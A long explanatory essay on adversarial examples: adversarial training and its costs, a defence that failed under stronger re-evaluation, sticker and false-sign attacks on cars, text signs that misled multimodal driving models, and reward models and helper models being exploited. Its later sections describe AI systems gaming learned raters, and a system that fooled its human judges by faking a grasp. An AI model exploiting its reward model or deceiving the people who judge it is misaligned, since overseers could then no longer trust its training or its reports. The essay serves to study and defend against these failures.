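Here x is a picture, y its correct label, δ the attacker's change, L the error and E the average over pictures. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem of finding the allowed change that most increases the network's error with its current weights. The outer minimum is the developer's problem of finding weights for which even that change does little harm. If the error on a picture were small for every allowed change, no attack within the budget could succeed on it.

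Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network. Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent, which starts from a random point within the budget and repeats the gradient-sign step:

x ← clip(x + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))).

Here α is the step size, and clip moves any pixel value more than ε from the original to the nearest value within that limit. After a few of these steps, the developer updates the weights using the altered pictures and their correct labels, then attacks the updated network again.

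The method depends on the search finding changes nearly as harmful as the worst one. To check this, Mądry and colleagues ran the search from 100,000 random starting points for each of several pictures. The runs ended in many different places, but the error was very similar in all of them. They conjectured that no gradient-based attack would do much better.

The conjecture has held up fairly well. The paper's CIFAR-10 network classified 46% of pictures correctly under the paper's strongest attack, which could change each pixel value by at most 8/255 of its range. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, lists the network at 44.04% and an ordinary network at 0% under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks.

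Failing to find a harmful change does not prove that none exists. Some developers therefore train networks for which they can prove, for some pictures, that no allowed change will cause a mistake, but these networks are less accurate on unaltered pictures. One from 2020 on the same leaderboard provably resists every allowed change on 32.24% of test pictures and classifies only 44.73% of unaltered pictures correctly.

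### The cost in computing and accuracy

Adversarial training is slow because the developer has to attack every picture before the network learns from it. With the usual ten-step attack, each training step takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one, according to *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. The network also has to be larger than an ordinary one, because its boundary has to separate the training pictures and also avoid the small cube of allowed changes around each of them. Mądry and colleagues found that small networks could not do this reliably.

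Developers can save time by training with single-step attacks, but this sometimes fails completely. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports that, with an attack budget of 12/255, a network trained this way classified 80.23% of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures correctly but had a robust accuracy of 0%. A developer who checked only ordinary accuracy would not notice the failure. A modified single-step method avoided it and reached a robust accuracy of 32.13%, though ordinary accuracy fell to 71.12%.

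Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, shortened adversarial training by doing most of it with weak attacks on pictures reduced to 112 by 112 pixels, then finishing briefly with stronger attacks on full-sized pictures. In one test, the smaller pictures cut computation by about 75% and lowered robust accuracy by only two percentage points.

Robust training also reduces accuracy on unaltered pictures. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared 186 robust networks with ordinarily trained ones. Robust networks that had an ordinary counterpart of exactly the same design were on average 7.9 percentage points less accurate on CIFAR-10 with the 8/255 budget, 8.5 points on ImageNet and 14.0 points on CIFAR-100, which has equally small pictures in 100 classes. Even a small gap can mean many more mistakes. The most robust network on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard gets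 6.3% of unaltered pictures wrong, about 13 times the 0.5% error rate of the best ordinary network.

Some of this loss may be unavoidable, because a robust network has to give up patterns that are useful but fragile. Developers can recover part of the loss by combining networks. One RobustBench entry that mixes an ordinary network with a robust one has an ordinary accuracy of 95.19% and a robust accuracy of 69.71%.

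### Protection against other kinds of change

Adversarial training protects a network against the changes it was trained on, but other changes may still fool it. An L∞ budget of 8/255 allows any picture within a small cube around the original. An L2 budget of 0.5, also common for CIFAR-10, allows any picture within a ball that lies partly outside the cube. Within the ball, an attacker can change 63 pixel values by 16 brightness steps each, twice the L∞ limit. Training on the cube does not directly teach the network to classify such pictures correctly. Some harmless changes lie far outside both shapes. For example, shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel can change the values along sharp edges by 100 steps or more, although people see the same photograph.

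*Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten networks from the CIFAR-10 leaderboard with three norms and concludes that such tests expose otherwise hidden worst-case failures. How serious these failures look depends on the budget chosen for each norm, and there is no natural way to match an L2 budget to an L∞ budget.

Training against one kind of change also gives some protection against others. Wang and colleagues trained their largest network only against L∞ changes, but it also beat the best earlier L∞-trained networks by about 14 percentage points against L2 changes and 13 points against L1 changes, where the limit is on the total change across all pixel values.

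### Robust accuracy today

The table shows how the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 8/255 has risen. The figures up to 2024 come from RobustBench, which lowers a score if someone finds a stronger attack.

| Year | Robust accuracy | Accuracy of the same network on unaltered pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 44.04% | 87.14% |
| 2019 | 59.53% | 89.69% |
| 2020 | 65.87% | 91.10% |
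| 2021 | 66.56% | 92.23% |
| 2023 | 71.07% | 93.27% |
| 2024 | 73.71% | 93.68% |
| 2025 | 74.97% | 95.76% |

Wu, Song and colleagues reported the 2025 result in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*. It was not on the leaderboard in April 2026, when the 2024 network was still in first place. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranked that network first in June. Robust and ordinary accuracy have risen together, so developers have thus far improved robustness without any further loss of ordinary accuracy.

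Much of the recent progress came from training on more pictures. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training pictures, so developers use image generators to make millions more. Wu and colleagues used 50 million generated pictures to train a vision transformer, a type of network that earlier researchers had considered unsuitable for robust training on small datasets.

On ImageNet, researchers usually limit perturbations to 4/255, half the limit for CIFAR-10. In 2024, Wang and colleagues reached a robust accuracy of 71.0%, 11.4 points above the previous record, by training a network with a billion weights on more than a billion pictures from the web. Bunzel reports that MeanSparse, another network from 2024, scored 62.12% under AutoAttack.

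CIFAR-100 has proved much harder. The top network on RobustBench has a robust accuracy of only 42.66%, and Wu and colleagues reached 44.07%.

### How much more computing would help

Bartoldson and colleagues, who trained the leading network on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, also estimated how far the method could go. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on up to 100 million generated pictures and fitted a formula to the results. If the generated pictures were as good as real ones, the error would be

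L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training pictures, and the other quantities are constants estimated from the experiments. As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero, but E remains. It corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 90%.

Getting there would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, up to a billion times as many as their best network needed. That would take some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors available in 2024. Simply making networks and training sets larger is therefore not a practical way to remove the vulnerability.

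The estimate extends the trend far beyond any experiment and assumes the same family of networks and training method. Better methods can change the trend. Bartoldson and colleagues beat the previous record by about one point, using the same amount of computation and a network less than a third the size, because they chose a better balance between the number of weights and the number of training pictures.

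The limit of 90% may partly reflect faults in the test. The team judged 727 of the attacked pictures invalid because they no longer clearly showed the labelled object. Without those pictures, the network's score rises from 73.71% to 79.49%, and the estimate for people rises from 90.46% to 96.46%.

These figures do not set a ceiling for every network, because the attack targeted one particular network. An attack on another would produce different pictures, and more or fewer of them would confuse people. But pictures that confuse people explain only a small part of the gap, since the network still fails on about a fifth of the pictures that people can recognise.

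Preliminary results from Bartoldson and colleagues suggest that attacks during training also produce pictures that no longer match their labels. This may make training less effective, because the network could be learning to label something that looks like a frog as a cat.

### A defence that failed under stronger attacks

Because adversarial training takes so much computation, researchers keep looking for alternatives. Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, proposed one based on human vision. Our eyes constantly make small movements, so the brain receives many slightly different views of an object. The researchers imitated this by giving a network four copies of each picture together, at resolutions from 32 by 32 down to 4 by 4 pixels, with random noise, shifts and changes in contrast and colour.

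They also used the network's inner layers. When an attack made the network classify a dog as a car, the activity in earlier layers still looked mostly like the activity for a dog, so they trained a separate classifier on each of several layers and combined the answers with a rule called CrossMax. After some rescaling, CrossMax ranks the layers' scores for each class and uses a middle or lower-ranked one, such as the third-highest. Suppose an attack makes one of five layers give "car" a score of 20, while the other four give it 1, and all five give "dog" 4. The average is higher for "car" (4.8 to 4), but the third-highest score is higher for "dog" (4 to 1).

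Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported that their network reached a robust accuracy of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 without adversarial training. With a little adversarial training, the figures rose to about 78% and 51%, which would have been records. Attacks on the network also produced changes that people could recognise as features of the target class, as attacks on robust networks often do.

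Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the publicly released version of the defense, which does not use adversarial training, and found signs of gradient masking. In gradient masking, a network's gradients do not point towards nearby inputs that the network misclassifies, so an attack that follows the gradients fails even though such inputs exist. The defense's random changes made the network's error jump up and down so sharply that the attack could not reach those inputs.

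They confirmed this by testing the attack. They changed the network's last layer so that every picture would certainly have an adversarial example nearby, then ran the original attack. It found one for only 60% of the pictures.

Zhang and colleagues then built a stronger attack from known techniques. The table shows robust accuracy on 100 test pictures with a budget of 8/255. From the third row on, each row adds a technique to the attack in the row above.

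| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack, as in the original evaluation | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| Projected gradient descent with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Design the changes on a copy that averages the layers instead of using CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Average the gradient over many random versions of the picture | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More steps and a different measure of error | 11.3% | 13.8% |

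These figures come from only 100 pictures, so they could be off by several points, but that cannot account for a 50-point drop on CIFAR-10. Zhang and colleagues did not test the adversarially trained version because its code was not public, so the figures of 78% and 51% remain unconfirmed.

The attackers' first version also had an error. It worked in stages, and each stage measured the allowed change from the previous stage's result instead of from the original picture, so the final changes could be ten times larger than the limit. Fort found the error, and the figures above come from the corrected version. It saves the altered pictures, and a separate program then tests them on the original defence.

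Similar corrections are common. RobustBench lowered the robust accuracy it lists for a MeanSparse network on CIFAR-10 from 75.28% to 73.10% after a stronger attack, and that of another defence from 18.50% to 7.40%. Bunzel's comparison still used the old figure of 75.28%. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) attributes much of the false sense of security about defences to mismatched models, unverified code and uneven computing budgets. It introduces a benchmark that ranks attacks so that developers can choose a strong one.

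### Whether more human-like networks are more robust

Fort and Lakshminarayanan expected a network to be robust if attacks on it produced changes that people could recognise. The re-evaluation counts against using this as a test, because attacks on their network produced such changes and the network was still easy to fool.

*Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (Hoak, Li and McDaniel, 2025) compared the robust accuracy of 118 networks with their results on 106 benchmarks, many of which measure how closely a network matches brain activity or human behaviour. Average similarity to people and brains was only weakly correlated with robustness, but some individual benchmarks predicted robustness well, especially those that measure how networks respond to texture and shape. Training a network to resemble people in general may therefore do little for robustness. Changing how it uses texture and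 shape could do more, but a correlation across existing networks can't establish that.

Adversarial training makes networks somewhat more human-like. Reznik and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people saw pictures that an ordinary network and a robust one classified differently, and their answers tended to match the robust network's. Changes designed with robust networks also mislead people far more often than changes designed with ordinary ones. But the resemblance is limited. In Reznik and colleagues' own study, more robust networks did not match people's answers more often, and Salvatore and colleagues found that even the most robust networks assign a much wider range of pictures to each class than the photographs of that class cover.

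### A partial cure

Adversarial training has raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from zero to about 75% at the usual perturbation budget, which would have been impossible if adversarial examples were inevitable for every classifier at that budget. The remaining errors do not look inevitable either, since people can recognise most of the pictures that fool the best networks. Researchers have kept improving results with better training data and different network designs, although gains have shrunk since 2020.

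But the problem is far from solved. CIFAR-10 has tiny pictures and only ten classes, and the attacker may make only one kind of small change. After years of work on this simplified task, the best networks still fail on a quarter of the pictures. An attacker who can choose from ten random pictures has about a 94% chance of finding at least one that fools the network.

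## When the vulnerability matters for systems in use

An attacker can still fool the best CIFAR-10 networks on about a quarter of test pictures, but a misclassified frog harms nobody. For an outside attacker to do real harm through such errors, four conditions must hold:

1. Someone gains from the error.
2. That person can alter what the system receives.
3. No easier method achieves the same end.
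4. No other sensor, rule or person catches the error in time.

Road signs, content filters and AI agents meet these conditions to very different degrees.

### What real attackers can change

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argued in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that most research on defences had little to do with security. In the usual experiment, the attacker is given a random picture and may change it only slightly. Gilmer and colleagues asked who would face such limits in practice, and sorted attackers by what they are free to submit.

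| What the attacker can submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given input with changes that nobody can detect | No convincing example |
| A given input with any change that preserves its content | A pirated broadcast of a boxing match |
| Any input that looks ordinary | A disguise that has to pass both a face-recognition camera and a guard |
| Any input that delivers a certain content | Spam or malware |
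| Anything at all | A fake face that unlocks a stolen phone |

Video pirates crop the picture or film a television screen, and their viewers tolerate the result. Someone who wants to get past a guarded checkpoint would choose a good mask over patterned glasses, because the mask fools the guard as well as the camera. Someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works at every distance and in any light. Wind knocks signs over too, so a self-driving car has to cope with missing signs.

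Gilmer and colleagues also tested attacks that ignore the limit on how much each pixel may change. They used a digit classifier from Mądry and colleagues that nobody had broken within its L∞ limit of 0.3. The classifier's accuracy fell to 0% when they changed only the background and left the digit clearly readable. Drawing random lines across the pictures also caused errors, after a median of six tries. An attacker may not need to alter pictures at all, and could instead submit ordinary ones until the model gets one wrong. Defences that lower accuracy on ordinary pictures make this easier.

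Goodfellow, a co-author, disagreed with part of this in the paper. He argued that the number of errors matters less to security than whether an attacker can easily find them, repeat them and transfer them to other models. Gradient-sign attacks make all three possible, although they reach only a vanishingly small part of image space. Goodfellow also defended work on small perturbations as basic research that might help security later, and suggested choosing between models according to how often they are likely to face attackers.

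A short calculation shows how this works. Let q be the share of inputs that come from attackers, and suppose that an error on one of these costs c times as much as an ordinary error. A robust network that gives up a points of ordinary accuracy and gains b points under attack is worth using if

q / (1 − q) > a / (c · b).

If a defense lowers accuracy by 8 points on ordinary inputs and raises it by 70 on attacked ones, and all errors are equally harmful, attackers would have to supply about 10% of the inputs for the defense to be worthwhile. If errors on attacked inputs are 100 times as harmful, about 0.1% is enough. But the gain has to hold for attacks that people would really use, and the digit classifier gained nothing against altered backgrounds.

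Gilmer and colleagues accept that subtlety can also help an attacker, because a less noticeable attack is easier to deny and may go undetected for longer. If an attacker knocks down a stop sign, every driver can see it and someone will put it back up. A few stickers might stay on the sign for weeks and affect only the cars that rely on software to read signs.

### Printed attacks on road signs

By early 2017, OpenAI reported, researchers had printed adversarial pictures on ordinary paper, photographed them with a phone and still fooled a classifier. That summer, researchers disagreed about whether this would work from a moving car. One group photographed altered stop signs from different distances and angles, found that networks classified most of the photographs correctly, and concluded there was little to worry about. Another group designed stickers that worked over a range of distances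 and angles. According to Fortune's *Researchers show how simple stickers could trick self driving cars* (2017), four rectangular stickers made a network read a stop sign as a speed limit sign fairly consistently. But the researchers had trained that network themselves, and they wrote that the attack would probably not work unchanged on existing self-driving cars.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested this on commercially available cars. They rebuilt three published attacks, including the 2017 sticker method, and tried to hide stop signs and speed limit signs from four popular car models made in 2023 or 2024. They tested 30 combinations of attack, sign and car, three times each. Two combinations worked every time and the other 28 never did, an overall success rate of 6.67%. The original papers had reported an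 average of 51.6% when attacks transferred between research models. Both successes hid a stop sign from the same car, and one used the 2017 method.

The researchers suspect that the cars' memory for signs is a major reason for the low success rate. In three of the four cars, once the software had detected a sign, it stored the sign until the car had driven past that spot, even if the researchers had taken the sign away a minute earlier. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work at every moment when the camera could detect it. To make a false sign appear, it has to work only once. If an attack succeeds at each of k moments with probability p, independently, then

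P(hiding a real sign) = pᵏ,

P(showing a false sign) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If a system has ten independent chances to detect a sign and remembers any detection, an attack that hides the sign 90% of the time at each chance keeps it hidden throughout only 35% of the time. An attack that makes the system detect a false sign 10% of the time at each chance succeeds at least once 65% of the time. Successive camera images are not independent, so the real difference is smaller. Still, when Wang and colleagues took memory into account, the success rates of some published hiding attacks fell from 50–90% to 6.6% or less, even when the attacker had full access to the model.

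Memory can't fully explain the cars' resistance, because the fourth car didn't store signs and also resisted every attack. The tests may also have been too easy because the cars drove at 5 miles per hour for safety. At that speed, a camera has about 22 seconds to detect a sign from 50 metres away, compared with less than 4 seconds at 30 miles per hour. Wang told UC Irvine (2025) that such stickers are cheap and easy to make, so cost would not deter many attackers.

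False signs have proved much more effective, as the memory effect would predict. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) designed patterns that resemble logos or street art and drove cars from two leading brands past them, ten times for each scenario. In 97% of the runs, the car displayed a 5 km/h speed limit or a warning about children crossing. In a user study, 21% of people thought the images contained a real sign, compared with 90% for images of genuine signs.

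These patterns work partly because people and detectors rely on different cues. When Ma and colleagues left the lettering out of their imitation stop signs, people recognised 19% of them as stop signs, while the detector reported a stop sign in 82%. One defence reduced the attack's success rate to 44%, but the detector then found only 4% of genuine signs. Another preserved 97% of genuine detections but left the attack's success rate at 83%.

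A false sign on the dashboard does not necessarily cause an accident. In the road tests, the researchers counted an attack as successful if the car displayed the sign, but a driver would normally ignore a 5 km/h limit on a motorway. They tested the effect on driving only in a simulator, where a false stop sign stopped the car in all ten runs.

Even a successful attack on a detector may not change how a car drives. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites earlier work in which attacks that caused more than 70% of detections to fail could still have no effect on a complete driving system, which also includes tracking, planning and control. It also cites an attack that the rest of the system did not prevent, in which patches on the road made a lane-centring system leave its lane before a driver could have reacted.

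Whether anything else catches the error therefore matters most on the road. According to the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026), black-and-white stripes can make a vehicle misjudge its distance from an obstacle, which could cause a collision. A car that relies on cameras alone has no radar measurement to reveal the mistake. A driverless car has nobody on board to overrule a false speed limit, so it needs another check, such as a map of known signs.

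### Filters and surveillance cameras

Content filters meet the conditions more often than cars do. Spammers, pirates and people who post banned pictures gain when a filter fails. They control the whole file, they have to get past the filter to reach their audience, and often nobody checks the file until a user complains. Spammers design images from scratch to get an advertisement past the filter, and malware authors rewrite their programs in any way that keeps the programs working.

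These attackers have no reason to stay within 8 brightness steps, so high robust accuracy within that limit is weak evidence that a filter will stop them. Rules outside the model may protect a site more. Suppose a filter misses 1% of altered pictures, independently of one another. Someone who can keep uploading has a 63% chance of getting at least one of 100 pictures through. If the site closes the account the first time it detects a banned picture, and the person can't open another, they have a 1% chance of getting any through, because the first upload has to succeed. Trying is then seldom worthwhile.

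Surveillance cameras are similar, except that the person who wants the error may have a reason many people would consider legitimate. Gilmer and colleagues doubted that anyone would bother with an adversarial licence plate, because a person would just look at the photograph if a traffic camera misread the plate, and drivers could use a spray or a plate cover instead. This argument is weaker for camera networks that people search with software. Flock, which sells such cameras, says its system also identifies vehicles by make, colour, damage and other details, so covering the plate is not enough. And if the software doesn't register a car, probably nobody will look at the footage.

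In August 2026, the security researcher Bill Swearingen covered a Toyota in a computer-generated pattern and drove it past a Flock camera at the Def Con hacking conference. Carscoops' *A Hacker Wrapped A Toyota And Flock's Cameras Couldn't Tell* (2026) reports that the camera recorded the Toyota, but the software apparently failed to classify it as a car. TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026) reports that Swearingen had run about 31 million tests beforehand and wants to help people "opt out of being tracked". The pattern's reliability is unknown because this was a single demonstration. The pattern is garish, which fits the view that real attackers don't need invisible changes.

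### Agents that act on what they see

Attackers have a stronger motive to fool an AI agent that views web pages and can send messages or spend money than to fool a picture classifier. They can put an adversarial image on a web page, in an advertisement or in an email, and wait for an agent to view it. They don't have to be near the victim, and the same image can reach many agents.

The clearest test results come from robots rather than web agents. Burbano and colleagues placed signs with written text in view of vehicles and drones steered by multimodal models, which take text and images as input. According to heise online's *Manipulated Road Signs*, the signs misled systems based on OpenAI's GPT-4o more than 70% of the time across all scenarios, and those based on the open model InternVL about half the time. With real remote-controlled cars, the attack succeeded 87% of the time. The Decoder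 reports a 95.5% success rate against a system that tracks objects from a drone. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the rates for current models could be quite different.

People can read these signs, and the driving model could recognise the pedestrians in front of it and still make a dangerous turn because it treated text in the scene as an instruction. The signs are therefore not adversarial examples in the sense of changes that people would not notice or that make a model misidentify an object. Adversarial training on small pixel changes would not fix this, because the model recognises the scene correctly and then makes a bad decision.

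Attackers often have easier options than altering an image, since an agent that reads a web page may also follow instructions in its ordinary text. But subtle changes could be more useful against agents than against cars, because a user looking at the same page might notice a written instruction and miss a faint pattern. In the user study mentioned earlier, people missed most of the slightly altered pictures even when looking for them. Agents may therefore come closest to the case that Gilmer and colleagues could not find. Even here, though, the attacker can usually start from any ordinary-looking picture rather than a particular one.

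The harm depends on what the agent may do without asking. If an agent can only summarise pages, a misleading image produces a bad summary. If it can make payments, the same error can cost its user money, unless a spending limit or a request for confirmation stops the payment. A spending limit works even if the model has been completely fooled, but a confirmation request is less reliable because the user may approve it without checking.

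### Attacks outside the laboratory

There appear to be few well-documented cases of criminals using subtly altered pictures to cause harm. The results for cars, robots and the Flock camera all come from researchers' tests. The best-documented malicious attacks are on filters, by spammers, pirates and malware authors who make whatever changes they like.

A lack of reports is only weak evidence that attacks are rare. A filter that misses a picture usually leaves no record of the mistake, and a crash investigator may have no reason to examine a sticker on a sign. But attackers also have easier methods, which probably explains the lack of reported attacks on road signs. This explanation is less reassuring for agents, which people have used for a much shorter time and which give attackers more to gain.

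### Failures without an attacker

Robust accuracy measures only worst-case performance, but models also make visual mistakes when nobody is trying to fool them. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 tasks that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The tasks came in groups of four close variants.

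The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Getting all four variants of a task right four times each takes 16 correct answers in a row, and these models did so 85.8% of the time on average. If each answer had an independent 97% chance of being right, the figure would be only 61%. It was higher because the models' errors were concentrated on particular tasks. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from tasks that a model got wrong every time.

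About 73% of the wrong answers were errors of visual perception, mostly misjudged positions or directions and miscounted objects. An AI model classified the errors, and a second model's classifications gave 72%. Switching Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high reasoning effort raised its consistency score by 42.4 percentage points on mathematical and algorithmic tasks but by only 3.1 on visual ones. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 questions about images, also found consistent weaknesses on visual tasks that people find easy.

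The error rates in Kelly and colleagues' study don't show how often models fail in everyday use, because the researchers kept only tasks that at least one model had already got wrong. People make mistakes on these tasks too. Individuals were right 90.8% of the time on the 136 original questions from which the researchers made the variants.

Ordinary errors and attacks are still connected, because an attacker can reuse an ordinary error. In one group of spatial tasks, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. That variant produced 78 wrong answers in 108 tries, while the other three produced only 11 in total. Someone who came across such a picture could use it against several companies' models without calculating any perturbation. An agent that misreads 3% of the pictures it happens to encounter will make about 30 mistakes in 1,000 pictures. An attacker who knows one picture that the agent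 always misreads could send it 1,000 times and cause 1,000 mistakes.

People are well placed to catch many of these mistakes because they tend to find different tasks difficult than models do. In Kelly and colleagues' study, people did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right, and did well on counting objects and reading text in images, which were among the models' weakest tasks. Human checks are therefore likely to be more useful for an agent's perception than for its reasoning, as long as the person looks at the image and not just the agent's description of it.

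## When a system optimises against a learned judgement

Adversarial examples can cause trouble even without an attacker. Developers often use one model, a rater, to score another model's outputs, and then train or set the second model to find whatever scores highest. Like an attack, this search looks for inputs that get extreme scores from the rater. Some of those inputs deserve their scores, but others get them only because the rater behaves oddly on them.

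### One rater and ten million plans

Suppose a company uses a learned rater to choose a plan. The plans' true quality is normally distributed and measured in standard deviations above the average. For 99.99% of plans, the rater's score equals the true quality. For the other 0.01%, the score is a random number between 0 and 10, unrelated to quality. A computer generates plans, scores them and keeps the one with the highest score.

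| Plans searched | Chance that the chosen plan's score is wrong | Average true quality of the chosen plan |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 6.5% | 3.0 |
| 10,000 | 46% | 2.1 |
| 100,000 | 99.6% | 0.02 |
| 10 million | almost 100% | 0 |

A modest search finds better plans than a tiny one, but a search of ten million does no better than picking a plan at random. The best of the ten million plans has a true quality of about 5.3, but about 1,000 plans have wrong scores. About 470 of those scores are above 5.3, so the search picks one of those plans instead. The rater is equally accurate in every row of the table, so its average accuracy is almost no help in predicting how good the company's chosen plan will be.

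In general, the expected number of wrongly scored plans that beat the best real one is

n · e · s,

where n is the number of plans, e is the error rate and s is the share of errors that exceed the best real score. The search is reliable only while this number is well below 1. For ten million plans, the error rate would have to be far below one in five million.

The size of the errors matters too. If each error added 1 to a plan's true quality, a search of ten million plans would choose a wrongly scored one only about 1% of the time. If each error added 3, the search would nearly always choose an overrated plan, but its true quality would be about 3.2, which is still very good. The search fails completely only when some bad plans can get scores higher than the true quality of any plan.

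A second rater can help. Suppose it makes as many errors as the first, the errors are independent, and the company uses the lower of the two scores. The chance that the search picks a plan both raters misjudge is then only about 2%. But if the second rater shares even a tenth of the first one's errors, both misjudge about 100 plans, and the search almost certainly picks one of them. Adversarial examples often transfer between networks trained on similar data, so developers cannot assume that two raters fail independently.

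The example also favours the rater, because the search covers only ordinary plans. A search that follows gradients, or keeps modifying its best plan so far, soon reaches plans unlike any that the developers tested. In the spheres experiment, an attack found errors in a network that had made none on random points. Davis argues in *Ironing Out the Squiggles* that a rater that is right virtually all the time on natural inputs is not a safe guide for "an enormous search for unnatural (highly optimized) inputs".

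### Reward models and other helpers

Chatbot developers run a search of this kind when they use reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the developers train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The nonprofit research group FAR.AI warned in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) that reward models for language had given high scores to gibberish, even when developers kept updating them during training.

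Developers limit this by penalising the chatbot for moving away from its original behaviour. The training then maximises

E[r(x)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where r(x) is the reward for answer x, π₀ and π describe how likely the chatbot is to give each answer before and after training, KL measures how much the two differ, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best solution makes the probability of each answer proportional to

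π₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β).

If a piece of gibberish was originally 10³⁰ times less likely than a sensible answer, its reward would have to be 69β higher before the chatbot gave both equally often. For a plausible but wrong answer that was only 10,000 times less likely, the reward would have to be only 9.2β higher. The penalty therefore keeps out gibberish much better than it keeps out errors that look like ordinary answers. A stronger penalty keeps out more of both but also allows less improvement.

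FAR.AI's argument applies beyond reward models, because most proposals for aligning a powerful AI system (making it act as people intend) rely on helper models to train or check it. If the system can exploit a helper, the proposal may fail. FAR.AI gave subjective estimates of this risk.

| How developers use the helper | Main system's ability to exploit it | Incentive to exploit it | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
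| As a reward model | Medium | High | High |
| To help people judge work they can't easily check themselves | Medium | High | High |
| As a base model that consults copies of itself to become more capable | High | Low | Medium |
| As a model for imitating human demonstrations | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| To audit the main system | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

The risk is highest where the helper's score is the training goal, because training rewards every successful exploit. Imitation is safer because the system only has to match what people did, but this limits it to roughly human ability. A base model that consults copies of itself does better if it avoids questions that would make the copies fail, though a single bad answer could cause errors in the rest of its reasoning.

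A developer who has spent heavily on a system is unlikely to scrap it after one failed audit. If the developer adjusts the training and runs the audit again, each round selects a little for systems that pass, whether or not they are safe. This weakens the apparent safety advantage of auditing tools, which is that the main system gets no reward for fooling them.

One reply is that people can correct the helper during training, by labelling the new examples and retraining it as soon as the main system starts to exploit an error. In the plan example, a reviewer who worked down from the highest score would have to reject about 470 overrated plans before reaching the best real one, which is tedious but possible. This approach depends on people recognising the bad plans and correcting the helper faster than the main system finds new errors. FAR.AI cites a system that learned during training to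 look as if it had grasped an object without grasping it, which fooled the people judging it.

FAR.AI put the chance of solving adversarial robustness before transformative AI at 20%, of solving it only afterwards at 45%, and of never solving it at 35%. It counted the problem as solved if nobody can practically exploit a system to cause a catastrophe, even if the system still makes occasional errors. Its most hopeful precedent is cryptography, where code-breakers defeated one cipher after another until designers produced some that have withstood decades of attack. FAR.AI was most enthusiastic about a neglected alternative, designing alignment methods that still work when the helpers have weaknesses.

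### Yudkowsky, Christiano and Davis

How much error such methods must tolerate depends on how robust machine learning can become. Yudkowsky and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano disagreed about this in 2018, in an exchange that *Ironing Out the Squiggles* reproduces. Yudkowsky called it one of two critical points on which he differed from Christiano's research plan. He predicted that by the time anyone built a general AI with machine learning, every competitive method based on gradient descent would still have "weird squiggles" that a powerful intelligence could find, and that no feasible amount of extra computing would remove them. He would still have recommended giving Goodfellow a billion dollars to work on the problem if Goodfellow could use it.

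Christiano's best guess was that a network needs more capacity, and so more data, to classify every altered picture correctly than to get most of them right. With enough of both, he thought, adversarial training would probably work. He asked whether Yudkowsky wanted to predict the opposite.

Later results on images support part of each view. Larger networks and more training images have made models much more robust, as Christiano expected. But Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that even 90% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 would take an impractical amount of computing with current methods, which is closer to what Yudkowsky expected. Christiano's side can reply that better methods have already beaten earlier trends. Even 100% would not settle the matter, Yudkowsky's side can still object, because the tests allow only tiny changes to a photograph and a powerful search could try any input.

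Davis's essay gives the hopeful reading of this evidence. Mądry and colleagues attacked a robust digit classifier with larger and larger changes. Its accuracy held up fairly well until the L2 change reached about 4, and by then the attack was making changes people could understand, such as deleting part of the loop of a 9 to make a 4 or a 7. Davis sees a similar sign in Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo's attacks on robust networks, which also changed what people saw. If an attack on a network has to change what a picture looks like to people, the network's categories must be fairly close to theirs. Davis concludes that better and perhaps more expensive methods may remove the squiggles, but warns that the problem isn't solved.

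In a comment on *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, one reader objected that adversarial training seems to patch symptoms. Adversarial training also needs two things that developers of a powerful AI would not have. The first is a limit on what the adversary may do, such as 8 brightness steps, which has no equivalent for a superintelligent system searching for plans. The second is a correct label for every altered input. Changing a few pixels slightly doesn't stop a picture of a cat from being one, but a small change to a plan for the economy can greatly change its result. Developers could ask people to judge each plan, but that would be slow, and people might judge unusual plans badly.

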